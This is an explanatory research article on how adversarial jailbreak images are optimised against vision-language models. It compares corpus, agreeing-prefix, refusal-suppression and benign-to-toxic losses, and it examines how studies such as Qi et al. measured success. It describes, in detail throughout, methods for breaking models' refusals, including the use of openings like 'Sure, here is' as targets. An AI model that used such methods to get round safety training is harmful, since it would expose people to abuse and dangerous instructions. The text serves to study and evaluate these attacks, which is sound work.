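# Choosing the Optimization Objective for Adversarial Jailbreak Images in Vision-Language Models

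## What does an optimiser aim for when it makes a jailbreak image?

A jailbreak image is a picture that gets an AI model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The models concerned are vision-language models (VLMs): language models that also take images, such as the assistants that describe a photograph or read a chart on request. To make a jailbreak image, a researcher starts from random noise or an ordinary photograph and runs an algorithm that changes the pixels in small steps, each step meant to lower a chosen number. That number is the objective, or loss. The technique comes from older work on adversarial examples, images with small alterations that make a classifier mislabel them. Two groups carried it over to VLMs at nearly the same time: Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, and Carlini, Nasr and colleagues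 (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*

An optimiser adjusts the image to lower a number called the loss. The researcher wants the image to make the model help with harmful requests, but no known loss both measures this directly and is quick to compute. Every jailbreak image is therefore optimised for something else, usually the probability that the model outputs a particular piece of text. The choice of text affects both what the finished image does and what its reported success rate means.

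### From pixels to next-token probabilities

A language model turns each token, a word or fragment of a word, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A VLM also gives the language model vectors made from an image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a common design in which a vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and then mixes information between the vectors so that each also reflects the rest of the picture. A connecting layer converts the results to the size the language model expects. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring vectors until 256 remain.

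Researchers call these vectors visual tokens, although in this design they don't come from a fixed vocabulary and can take any value. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL they enter the language model's context exactly as the vectors for words do. In the newer Qwen3-VL, features from three depths of the vision encoder also feed directly into the first three layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

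After that the model does what any language model does. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one, picks a token, appends it, and repeats. Picking the most probable token each time is greedy decoding; drawing at random according to the probabilities is sampling. If $v$ is the image, $x$ the user's request and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ a response of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole response is the product of the steps:

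$$p(y \mid v, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ means all the response tokens before position $t$.

In most VLMs, every operation between the pixels and these probabilities is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how fast a tiny change to each pixel would raise or lower the probability of any chosen token. These rates form the gradient. Developers use gradients to adjust a model's weights during training, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels instead.

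Text can't be adjusted smoothly like this, because each change replaces one whole word with another. When Qi and colleagues ran a text attack with the same loss and target sentences as their image attack, it took roughly 12 times the computation. They also calculated that a 224 by 224 pixel image has about 10^362507 possible settings, while the 32 word tokens that would fill the same space in the model's context have about 10^128.

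Some models are not differentiable all the way from image to output. Meta's Chameleon, for example, rounds each image vector to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and rounding has no useful gradient. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of a small network to imitate the rounding step smoothly, then optimised images through each. With the imitation, both versions gave successful images for about 70% of requests. Images that worked on this approximation could still fail on the real model, and when the real rounding step was restored, the success rate fell to 47.5% for one version and zero for the other.

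### What refusal training changes

A language model trained only on internet text will continue almost anything. The simplest way to teach it to refuse is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful requests with polite refusals, mix these pairs into ordinary training data, and adjust the weights to make the paired responses more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts after training on data that contained only about 5% refusals. Developers commonly follow this with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate highly.

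This training makes harmful answers improbable but not impossible, so a jailbreak image can still elicit them. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three text models and found that the method, and not only the data, changes how the model computes a refusal internally.

Not all current models rely on a sharp choice between answering and refusing. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe completion, an approach described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so the model can earn it by answering a borderline question in general terms and leaving out the dangerous detail. Such a response may contain no apology or refusal, so an attacker who aims only to remove "I'm sorry" could succeed and still get nothing useful.

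### Cross-entropy and teacher forcing

Most of the objectives in this field start from the same loss. The researcher picks a target response $y$ and measures how improbable the model finds it:

$$L(v) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

This loss is cross-entropy, averaged over the target's tokens (some papers use the sum instead). With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 adds 0 to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

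The most important detail is the condition $y_{<t}$. When the loss scores the fifth token of the target, it supplies the target's first four tokens as though the model had already written them, however unlikely the model was to do so. This is called teacher forcing, which *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces to Williams and Zipser in 1989. Its advantage is speed. Carlini and colleagues point out that checking a freely written response requires running the model once for every token and then sending gradients back through all of those runs, whereas a fixed target needs a single run. The drawback is exposure bias, a mismatch that arises because the loss scores the model's predictions given the target's earlier tokens, while in use the model continues from tokens it wrote itself.

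Supervised refusal training uses this same loss, but the developer changes the weights on fixed inputs to make refusals likely, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes one input to make some other text likely. Qi and colleagues describe their attack as technically the same procedure as prompt tuning, but with a malicious task. Prompt tuning is a standard way of adapting a frozen model to a new task by optimising part of its input.

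### The ideal objective, and why everyone uses a substitute

What would the attacker optimise if computation were free? Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, a paper on text attacks, write the answer down. Take a harmful request $x$ and a judge that decides, for any response, whether it is a real success: complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. Let $H_x$ be the set of all responses that pass. Then minimise

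$$-\log \sum_{y \in H_x} p(y \mid v, x)$$

with the image $v$ here standing in for their text prompt. The sum is the total probability that the model produces any response the judge would accept, and it doesn't matter which one.

$H_x$ is too large to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 different sequences of 200 tokens, and even the small fraction that would satisfy the judge is far too many to enumerate. An optimiser could instead sample responses from the model and average the judge's scores, but early in an attack on a model with good refusal training, nearly every sample is a refusal, and an average of zeros doesn't indicate how to change the pixels. The gradient also cannot pass directly through the random choice of tokens.

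The ideal objective can be estimated, though not evaluated exactly. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025), which covers only text attacks, uses an estimator from reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of sampled responses that the judge scores as more harmful than the other samples, and lowers the probability of the rest. To avoid getting only zero scores, the method adds hand-picked responses to the samples, including the usual agreeing opening. This approach requires extra generation and judging, and the added samples introduce some bias.

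The ideal objective also adds up the probabilities of successful responses before taking the logarithm, which makes it much easier to satisfy than most of its replacements. Suppose two responses would both count as successes, one with probability 0.5 and the other with probability one in a million. The ideal loss is about 0.69, and the second response can stay unlikely. Adding a separate loss for each response gives 14.5, nearly all of it from the second response. Optimising over a list of target sentences in this way therefore requires all of them to be likely, when one would be enough.

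The substitutes fall into four families, and each leaves something open:

- A corpus objective raises the probability of a fixed set of harmful sentences, as in the work of Qi and colleagues, where the loss includes no user request at all and so leaves open whether the model will answer one.
- A prefix objective raises the probability of an agreeing opening such as "Sure, here is", the approach of Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, and leaves open everything after the opening.
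- A refusal-suppression objective lowers the probability of refusal wording, or weakens the internal signal that precedes it, and leaves open what the model writes in place of a refusal.
- An embedding objective brings a vector inside the model close to the vector of chosen content, which in *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) took access to the vision encoder alone, and leaves open the entire response.

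Some papers combine these objectives. Rando and colleagues tested a loss that both rewards an agreeing opening and penalises a refusal. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) used full harmful answers as targets, each paired with its request. In one of its three datasets, every answer began with "Sure", so that target combined the corpus and prefix approaches.

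### Why the first token matters so much

The average loss can look low even when the model is unlikely to write the target. For example, an optimiser might bring the last 19 tokens of a 20-token target to a probability of 0.95 each under teacher forcing, while the first stays at 0.01. The loss is 4.61 for the first token and 0.05 for each of the others, which totals 5.58 and averages 0.28. That average corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.76, but the chance that the model writes the whole target when sampling is 0.01 × 0.95^19, or 0.38%.

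The low figure is not specific to the first token, because for a target of a given length, the average loss determines the probability of the whole target, however the loss is spread across positions. The average does not show where the model departs from the target, as a few variations on the example illustrate.

| First token | Each of the other 19 | Mean loss | Chance of the whole target when sampling | Does greedy decoding give the target? |
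|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.38% | No |
| 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.28 | 0.38% | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.83% | No |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 23% | Yes |

The top two rows have the same loss but opposite behaviour. When every token has a probability of 0.757, each is the most likely token at its position, so greedy decoding reproduces the whole target, and a sampled response will often start like the target and then drift into different wording. When the first token has a probability of 0.01, 99 responses in 100 start with something else, which in a model with refusal training is probably the start of a refusal. The high probabilities of the other 19 tokens then have no effect, because they apply only to a response that has already begun correctly. Raising them from 0.95 to 0.99 improves the loss but barely changes the behaviour. Longer targets make the problem even harder to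 detect from the mean loss, which drops below 0.10 when 99 high-probability tokens follow the unlikely one.

Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found this pattern in text-only attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model. They examined attack strings that reached a low loss but still failed, checking how highly the model ranked each target token under teacher forcing. Nearly every target token ranked at or near the top except the first, and the model opened with words such as "Sorry" instead. Giving more weight to the first few tokens in the loss did not fix the failures. Ignoring the loss when choosing a string, and trying every candidate from the search, raised success from 20% to about 77% of 30 requests. That comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, since a request counted as broken if any one of a very large pool of candidates worked.

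The first token is a weaker guide to the rest of the response than the example might suggest. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports on text models after fine-tuning on cyberattack data. Among 32 requests where the initial probability of refusal was above 0.9, 22 still led to harmful content later in the response. The fine-tuning had damaged the models' safeguards, so this result is weak evidence of how an intact model would respond to an image. It does show that refusing at the first token and refusing throughout are separate behaviours.

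### Did the loss fall, did the text appear, did the model comply?

A paper on jailbreak images can report success in three senses, and they need different evidence.

An attacker can check whether the loss fell during optimisation without generating any text. Checking whether the target text appears requires letting the model generate freely and comparing the result with the target. Carlini and colleagues used this second check to measure success. They chose a toxic phrase, optimised an image towards it, and searched the output for it. They reached 100% success on each of the early VLMs they attacked. In their text-only trials they had already noticed the limits of the method, since one model produced the abusive phrase and then said that it was joking.

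Most readers take "jailbreak" to mean that the model complies with new requests. Testing this requires requests not used in the optimisation and a judge to assess the responses. An image's success rate can be much lower on new requests than on the one it was optimised for. When Rando and colleagues optimised a separate image for each request, the better-performing target succeeded on about 70% of them. An image optimised on a single request succeeded on about 30% of others. Optimising one image over ten requests closed the gap with one of their two methods, which reached 72.5% on unseen requests, but only partly with the other, which reached 53.8%.

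A model can produce the target text and still give a harmless answer. Geisler and colleagues show a text attack in which the agreeing opening had a probability above 60%, but the model went on to write nothing harmful. A model may also comply fully in different words from the target, and a test that searches for the target will score that as a failure.

All three questions also depend on which model the researcher tests. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so the attack itself takes place in what researchers call the white-box setting. Transfer results come from showing the finished image to models that played no part in making it, which is the position of anyone attacking a commercial system whose weights are secret. (Some papers also use "transfer" for success on new requests to the same model. That is a different matter.)

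Schaeffer and colleagues ran the largest of these transfer tests, on more than 40 VLMs with open weights, and tracked the loss separately from a harmfulness score given by another AI model, Claude 3 Opus. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for, but almost none worked on other models, even when the researchers optimised against eight models together. The main exceptions were models very similar to the attacked one. On three that shared its starting point and differed only in having extra training data, the harmfulness score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. The loss on those three fell only slightly, so the loss curves alone would not have shown most of the change.

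Rando and colleagues likewise found no transfer between models, but Rahmatullaev and colleagues, who optimised one image on several VLMs at once, report success on architectures outside the training set. The studies used different models and different test requests, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A change in target text is unlikely to explain it alone, because Schaeffer and colleagues tried three sets of target answers in their attacks on single models, and none produced images that transferred.

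## Why can an image trained on hateful sentences weaken refusals on other subjects?

Qi and colleagues optimised a single image to make a VLM more likely to write 66 hateful sentences. The image also made the model more likely to write disinformation and give instructions for violent crimes, which the sentences didn't cover. They had not expected so wide an effect, and it isn't obvious why the loss they used would produce it.

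### A loss with 66 sentences and no request

To collect the sentences, the researchers prompted an early Llama model that had no refusal training to say vicious things, then removed repeats and harmless output by hand. Of the 66 that remained, 21 insult one gender, 28 insult one race and 17 attack humanity as a whole. If $y_1, \dots, y_{66}$ are the sentences and $v$ is the image, the loss is

$$L_{\text{corpus}}(v) = -\sum_{i=1}^{66} \log p(y_i \mid v)$$

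Each term is the cross-entropy of one sentence, with no user request $x$ in the context. Once the image is finished, the researchers place a harmful request after it and let the model write freely.

A low loss can come from pure memorisation. The 66 sentences are alternative responses to the same input, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1 (as long as no sentence is the opening of another). The loss is therefore lowest when each sentence has a probability of 1/66, which gives an average of ln 66 ≈ 4.19 per sentence. An image could reach that minimum by making the model pick one of the 66 at random and recite it. Such an image would be useless as a jailbreak, and only tests on other requests can distinguish it from one with a general effect.

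Carlini and colleagues kept an ordinary user message in the context and optimized the image to make the response begin with a single toxic phrase. They targeted the opening because they had found that a model that starts harmfully usually continues that way. They wanted to find out whether any input could defeat a model's safety training, so a separate image for each case was enough. Qi and colleagues instead wanted one image that would work with any request.

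The 100% success rate that Carlini and colleagues report measures control over a few words, in conversations that opened with harmless messages. They offer only examples of compliance with harmful requests. In one, the unattacked model refused to explain how to get away with murder, while the attacked model gave advice that they call rather poor, probably because the model itself wasn't very capable.

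### The analogy with prompt tuning

Qi and colleagues also use the likeness to prompt tuning to explain the wide effect of their image. Suppose a developer wants a frozen language model to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They put a few adjustable vectors in front of each review and optimise them on a small set of labelled examples. The vectors then work on new reviews too, because the model could already tell praise from complaint and the vectors only had to bring that ability out.

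In MiniGPT-4, the VLM that Qi and colleagues studied most closely, the 32 image vectors in front of the user's text act as the adjustable vectors, and the hateful sentences replace the labelled examples. Qi and colleagues describe these sentences as samples of what the model would write in a "jailbroken mode", and the image as moving the model into that mode.

The hateful sentences differ in wording and in whom they insult, but refusal training has made all of them improbable. Weakening the effect of that training would lower all 66 terms of the loss together, whereas memorisation has to encode each sentence separately. An optimiser that reduces the loss in small steps may well find the shared change first, and that change could also weaken refusals on other subjects.

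The analogy to prompt tuning is imperfect because the corpus loss doesn't reward doing a task. Prompt tuning uses examples that pair an input with the right output, but a model could satisfy the corpus loss by ignoring its user and insulting people at random. If the image still leads to relevant answers, the model must be following instructions as it learned to in ordinary training, and the image must be removing only its tendency to refuse. Qi and colleagues tested this explanation by examining the model's outputs, but did not check whether the image changed the internal signals that precede a refusal.

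### Forty harmful requests to MiniGPT-4

MiniGPT-4, from 2023, uses Vicuna, a chat model that learned from conversations with ChatGPT to decline harmful requests. Qi and colleagues wrote 40 harmful instructions in four categories, sampled 10 responses to each, and read them all. They counted a response as a success if it contained the harmful content requested.

They compared an ordinary image with several optimised ones. Some of these started from a photograph of a panda, with a limit on how far each colour value could change on the 0 to 255 scale. Another started from random noise and had no limit. The last column gives the results of their text attack, which was as long as the 32 image vectors.

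| Category | Ordinary image | Panda, changes of up to 16 | Noise, no limit | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack (abuse of a group) | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The model's output went beyond the content of the corpus. It included abuse of Jewish and Muslim people, LGBTQ+ people and people with disabilities, none of whom the 66 sentences target. The responses on violence included guides to murder and arson.

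The success rate rose by the most percentage points for identity attacks, the category closest to most of the corpus, but that category also had more room to rise than disinformation or violence. A fairer comparison is the relative fall in the share of attempts that failed, which with the unlimited image was 83% for disinformation, 71% for identity attacks, 68% for violence and crime, and 54% for hostility to humanity. On this measure, the effect does not weaken as subjects get further from the corpus, which is the best evidence for the paper's claim that the image is a general jailbreak.

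The evidence comes from few instructions. The published percentages are consistent with a split of 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions across the four categories. If that split is right, successes in the "hostility to humanity" category rose from 6 to 19 out of 30 responses, and all 30 responses were to the same three instructions. Across all 400 responses, the success rate rose from about 40% to 82%.

That 40% starting point matters more than the sample size. Without an attack, MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the requests for disinformation and for violent or criminal content. An image that increases compliance in a model that already complies often may do much less to one that refuses almost every time. The researchers also judged the outputs of their own attack. They acknowledge that manual evaluation has no agreed standard, and they describe their tests as a proof of concept.

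Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, largely settle the doubt about the judging. They reran the attack on MiniGPT-4 with the official code and counted a response only if it was relevant and useful as well as harmful. On the same 40 instructions, the attack raised the success rate from 30.8% to 81.5% for identity attacks, from 53.3% to 82.2% for disinformation, from 57.3% to 85.3% for violence and crime, and from 33.3% to 60.0% for hostility to humanity. These figures are close to the originals, and the group had little reason to inflate them because it was promoting a rival method. The rates without an attack were higher than in the original study, which confirms how weak the model's refusals already were.

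### Toxic continuations

Qi and colleagues ran a larger automatic test with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text snippets for a model to continue. They used 1,225 snippets that tend to produce toxic continuations. Two classifiers, Perspective API and Detoxify, scored each continuation from 0 to 1 on six kinds of toxicity. Qi and colleagues then counted the scores above 0.5.

With the unlimited image, the share of MiniGPT-4's continuations that Perspective API scored as toxic in at least one way rose from 34.8% to 66.0%. Detoxify gave a similar rise, from 29.1% to 61.0%. The increase varied across the six kinds of toxicity. Identity attacks rose from 2.7% to 17.4% and threats from 2.0% to 7.0%, but sexually explicit text rose only from 12.2% to 14.6%.

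The effect depends on the fine detail of the pixels. Adding noise to the unlimited image and restoring it with an image generator brought the toxic share back down to between 31% and 34%, roughly where it had been without an attack.

They also attacked a version of LLaVA with much stronger safety training. Its language model was Llama-2-13B-Chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback on attempts to misuse it. The researchers considered it the best aligned open model of the time. The share of toxic continuations rose from 9.2% to 50.6%. This partly addresses the worry about MiniGPT-4's weak refusals, since LLaVA started from a low rate. However, they tried the 40 instructions only on MiniGPT-4. The LLaVA result comes from asking it to continue text snippets, so it doesn't show whether the image would make LLaVA comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

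The transfer tests also measured toxicity. For each pair of models, the reported figure is for the most successful of four images. Images made on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, another VLM that uses Vicuna, but only from 9.2% to 17.9% on the Llama-2 model. With the MiniGPT-4 image made with no perturbation limit, the Llama-2 model's share was 6.5%, slightly below its rate with no attack. The larger transfer tests by Schaeffer and colleagues fit this pattern.

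### Does the effect favour subjects close to the corpus?

The image's effect looks less general in the automatic tests than with the 40 instructions. Qi and colleagues also gave MiniGPT-4 1,000 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers from another chatbot, and ran the responses through OpenAI's moderation tool. With the unlimited image, the tool flagged 23.2% of responses, up from 9.4%. The share flagged for harassment rose from 5.1% to 15.6%, and the share flagged for hate rose from 2.4% to 8.3%. Violence rose less, from 8.2% to 12.2%, and graphic violence stayed at 0.3%.

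The paper cites self-harm, a subject absent from the corpus, as a further sign that the jailbreak is universal. Responses flagged for self-harm content rose from zero to 0.7%.

The results probably lean towards hate partly because a moderation tool scored the responses. Such a tool reacts to wording, so it easily catches an insult but may pass a calm set of instructions for a crime. The paper warns that these tools miss a lot. In the 40-instruction test, readers checked for the requested content instead, and they found large gains in compliance on subjects far from hate. Both results make sense if the image weakens refusals in general and also gives the model's writing a hateful tone.

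Two attacks can make a model's output about equally toxic but have opposite effects on its compliance with harmful requests. The optimised text and the most tightly limited panda image had the same 66 sentences as their target, and they raised the share of toxic continuations on MiniGPT-4 to 54.8% and 53.6% respectively. Success on violence and crime rose to 80.0% with the image but fell to 24.0% with the text, less than half the rate without any attack.

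So hateful targets alone are not enough to produce a jailbreak. The text search never brought the loss as low as the images did, which could explain a weak effect but doesn't easily explain why the text made the model less compliant than no attack at all. A string of unrelated words may also distract the model from the request, so that it writes something hostile instead of the instructions. We can't choose between these explanations with only one optimised text on one model.

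The published tables compare the attack only with an ordinary image. A comparison with an image optimised on 66 harmless sentences would help show whether the hateful content matters. If that image also weakened refusals, the hateful content could not be the cause, and the explanation would have to be that any strongly optimised image disturbs the model's safety training.

Wang and colleagues tested the corpus image on 100 instructions from AdvBench, a widely used set of requests, mostly for dangerous or illegal advice. The success rate rose from 37% without an attack to 64%, a smaller gain than on the original 40 instructions. An image optimised to make the model begin its replies by agreeing reached 83%.

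The ranking reversed on the original 40 instructions, where the corpus image did better in all four categories. The margin was about one percentage point for violence and crime, but for hostility to humanity the corpus image's rate was 60.0%, compared with 6.7% for the other image. Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training data. The image with agreeing openings had been optimised on other AdvBench instructions and the corpus image on hateful sentences, so each worked better on requests that resembled its training data.

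They also describe how the corpus image fails. When they asked for a computer virus that damages files, the model wrote a tirade calling human beings carriers of a deadly virus. The response repeats words from the request and is plainly hateful, but it contains no program. In their view, optimising for toxicity damages the model's ability to follow instructions. A harsher reading is that such images only make a model continue text that is already toxic. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) instead optimises an image to produce toxic text from harmless prompts.

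Even so, the hateful sentences may contribute something that an agreeing opening lacks. When Wang and colleagues optimised an image first on the hateful sentences and then on agreeing openings, its success rate on AdvBench was 88% or 89% (the paper gives both figures), compared with 83% for agreeing openings alone. That difference of five or six instructions out of 100 could be due to chance.

### Later runs of the same evaluation

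Researchers have kept using the corpus objective. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) builds its corpus from 50 toxic sentences in AdvBench and attacks the 2024 model Qwen2-VL. In *Retention Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2024) repeated the original attack, starting from computer-generated faces instead of the panda. They changed each colour value by up to 16. On 50 snippets from RealToxicityPrompts, the toxic share of outputs averaged 42% for MiniGPT-4, 50% for InstructBLIP and 58% for LLaVA.

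The attack therefore does not depend on one photograph, but the order of the models is puzzling because Qi and colleagues, under the same limit, had found LLaVA the least toxic of the three, at 30.3%. The two groups may have tested different versions. Qi and colleagues kept LLaVA's language model frozen to preserve its safety training, while Li and colleagues describe a version whose developers had fine-tuned the language model together with the visual part. Li and colleagues do not report how often the models produced toxic output without the attack, so the size of the increase is unknown.

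The most recent run comes from Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*. Their method does without gradients. It shifts the image slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite one, compares the two losses, and estimates from the difference which way to move. The loss itself also differs from the original:

$$L(v) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid v, x)$$

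Here $x$ is a harmful text prompt, so the optimiser looks for an image that makes hateful sentences a likely response to a harmful request. The targets are a fixed set of harmful responses, as in the 2023 objective, but that objective included no text request.

Guan and colleagues tested the 40 instructions on all three models, with GPT-4o as the judge. With no limit on changes to the image, the success rate on violence and crime rose from 12.5% to 93.8% on InstructBLIP and from 15.4% to 90.0% on LLaVA. On disinformation, it rose from 30.0% to 90.0% on InstructBLIP and from 40.0% to 60.0% on LLaVA. If these numbers are sound, they fill the largest gap in the original study, because they show that models that seldom complied before can be made to comply on subjects far from the hateful training sentences.

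There are reasons to be careful with Guan and colleagues' results. In the main text, they say they averaged over ten responses per prompt, but in the appendix they say an attempt succeeded if at least one of the ten was harmful. Under the appendix's rule, a model that gives a harmful answer only 15% of the time would score 80%. Their rates for MiniGPT-4 without an attack also match, to the decimal, those that Qi and colleagues obtained by reading responses in 2023. If Guan and colleagues copied those rates, their reported gains on that model compare a human's judgments of the responses without an attack with GPT-4o's judgments of the responses under attack.

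The toxicity results have the same problem, but worse. All the rates without an attack again match the 2023 figures, including 9.2% for LLaVA. With an attack, LLaVA's toxic share was always between 59.8% and 61.6% across 12 images, made on three models and under four limits. It would be odd for such different images to have almost exactly the same effect. A LLaVA set-up that was already about 60% toxic would give the same pattern even if the images did nothing, and Li and colleagues had found a similar level, 58%, on their version.

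On MiniGPT-4, the images also raised identity attacks only from 2.7% to 3.7% of continuations, whereas the original attack reached 17.4% in 2023. The loss reportedly fluctuated without falling steadily. The model had not learned much from the hateful sentences, whatever raised the other kinds of toxicity. All three models are ones that Qi and colleagues attacked in 2023, and corpus images have done poorly on newer models.

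## Does such an image break refusal, or only continue toxic text?

An image optimised on hateful sentences could raise toxicity scores either by weakening the model's refusals or by making the model continue text that is already hateful. In *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, Hee-Seon Kim and colleagues at KAIST argue that the corpus objective works well for continuing toxic text but poorly for breaking refusals, and they propose a different loss to fix this.

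### Most of a hateful sentence follows hateful words

Their argument starts from teacher forcing, which means the model is given all the earlier words of a sentence when the corpus loss scores the next one. An example is a sentence of the form "Group G are W1, W2 and W3, and deserve W4", where each W is an insult or a threat.

| Words the loss supplies | Word to predict | Is the context already hateful? |
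|---|---|---|
| Group G are | W1 | No |
| Group G are W1, | W2 | Yes |
| Group G are W1, W2 and | W3 | Yes |
| Group G are W1, W2 and W3, and deserve | W4 | Yes |

Only W1 takes the text from neutral to hateful. For the other three, the loss has already supplied at least one insult as context, and a language model tends to continue in the style of the preceding text. Most of the optimization therefore trains the image to help the model continue abuse that has already begun.

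Counting words slightly overstates the argument. The gradient of cross-entropy pushes up a target token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If W1 starts at 0.001 and the other three at 0.2 each, the push on W1 is about 1 and the combined push on the others is 2.4, so continuation dominates at first. Once the other three reach 0.9, their combined push falls to 0.3, while W1 still gets nearly its full push if it remains improbable. A long optimisation should therefore work on the first hateful word too, though experiments are needed to show whether it succeeds.

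Kim and colleagues tested how often a toxic context leads to harmful text without an adversarial image. They gave a model an unaltered image and had it continue openings that ranged from mild to very toxic. The continuations were almost never harmful after mild openings, but were harmful about 20% of the time after the most toxic ones. Toxic openings clearly account for part of the effect seen with adversarial images, but an image could still greatly increase the rate of harmful text, even in a hateful context.

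### Test prompts that resemble the training text

The problem matters most when the test data resembles the training data. By Kim and colleagues' measure, 75% of the corpus that Qi and colleagues used is explicitly toxic in its wording, as is 71.4% of the RealToxicityPrompts subset on which many papers test their images. The figure for AdvBench is only 1.5%, because its requests are harmful in substance but worded in ordinary language. An image that only helps a model continue toxic text could therefore do very well on RealToxicityPrompts and fail on AdvBench.

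Results from Wang and colleagues give another reason to distrust the toxicity test. They ran the test on MiniGPT-4 with the corpus image and with the image optimised for agreeing openings, which had no hateful sentences among its targets. Perspective API flagged 67.2% of continuations with the corpus image and 72.0% with the other, compared with 34.3% without an attack. Detoxify flagged more with the corpus image, 62.0% compared with 56.3%. The hateful corpus had a clear effect only on the kind of toxicity. Perspective API found identity attacks in 18.1% of continuations with the corpus image and 6.4% with the other, which produced more profanity.

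A cautious model might refuse to continue a toxic snippet, so a rise in toxic continuations could mean either that the image weakened refusal or that it made the model's tone hateful. Researchers, including Guan and colleagues, still rely on this test. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* uses the same snippets and classifiers, but it also optimises its images towards agreeing replies in a second stage, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of the corpus objective alone.

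*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) describes a related weakness. Optimising an input on a fixed set of texts can produce replies that are toxic, as intended, but don't fit the conversation or answer the user's question. The paper does not count this as a problem for jailbreaks, because the user is the attacker. That seems too generous, since such replies may satisfy an attacker who wants only offensive text but are useless to one who asked for instructions.

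### Harmless phrases followed by toxic words

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to remove the hateful context. They wrote 71 harmless phrases, such as "Humans need", and paired them with 132 toxic words as targets. If $b_j$ is a harmless phrase and $w_j$ the toxic word paired with it, the new loss is, in outline,

$$L_{\text{B2T}}(v) = -\sum_{j} \log p(w_j \mid v, b_j)$$

where B2T stands for benign-to-toxic. A word may take several tokens, in which case the loss scores each of them. The user's message is empty, as in the original corpus objective, so the harmless phrase takes the place of words that the model has already written.

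Nothing in the phrase "Humans need" makes an insult likely, so only the image can raise its probability. Kim and colleagues conclude that the image alone must break the model's safety mechanisms. But an insult there is improbable partly because of safety training and partly because the sentence would make no sense. The word "trombone" would also be improbable there, even though models aren't trained to avoid it. An optimiser can lower this loss by weakening the model's safety mechanisms, by making its output less coherent, or by making 132 particular words more likely in every context.

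The training objective combines the new loss with the ordinary corpus loss. A parameter τ sets the new loss's share, which is kept small. The corpus loss rewards whole sentences, which probably helps keep the output readable. Neither loss includes a harmful request, so any compliance with one still has to be a side effect.

### Three images, four judges

The main experiment compares an ordinary image, a corpus image and a new image on InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, two 2023 models that both use Vicuna as their language model. Each colour value in the optimised images could change by up to 32.

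Four judges scored the responses. Perspective API and Detoxify flagged toxic wording using the same rule as in the earlier tests. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled each response safe or unsafe. GPT-4o rated responses from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted. The AdvBench results, given in per cent, depend heavily on the judge.

| Judge | InstructBLIP: ordinary | Corpus | New | LLaVA-1.5: ordinary | Corpus | New |
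|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 1.2 | 4.8 | 43.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| Detoxify | 0.6 | 7.8 | 44.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 12.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.1 | 77.9 | 83.6 | 16.9 | 25.5 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 14.3 | 48.3 | 76.4 | 9.2 | 15.9 | 47.5 |

The new image does better in every row. It is less clear how badly the corpus image did. On InstructBLIP, it looks like a near-total failure when scored by Perspective API, with a rise of 3.6 points compared with 42.3 for the new image. With GPT-4o as the scorer, the rise is 34 points, more than half the new image's rise. Since Detoxify flagged only 7.8% of the corpus image's responses, at least 40% of them got GPT-4o's top rating without being flagged by Detoxify. The requests contain almost no toxic wording, so an image that could only continue toxic text would not have produced this result.

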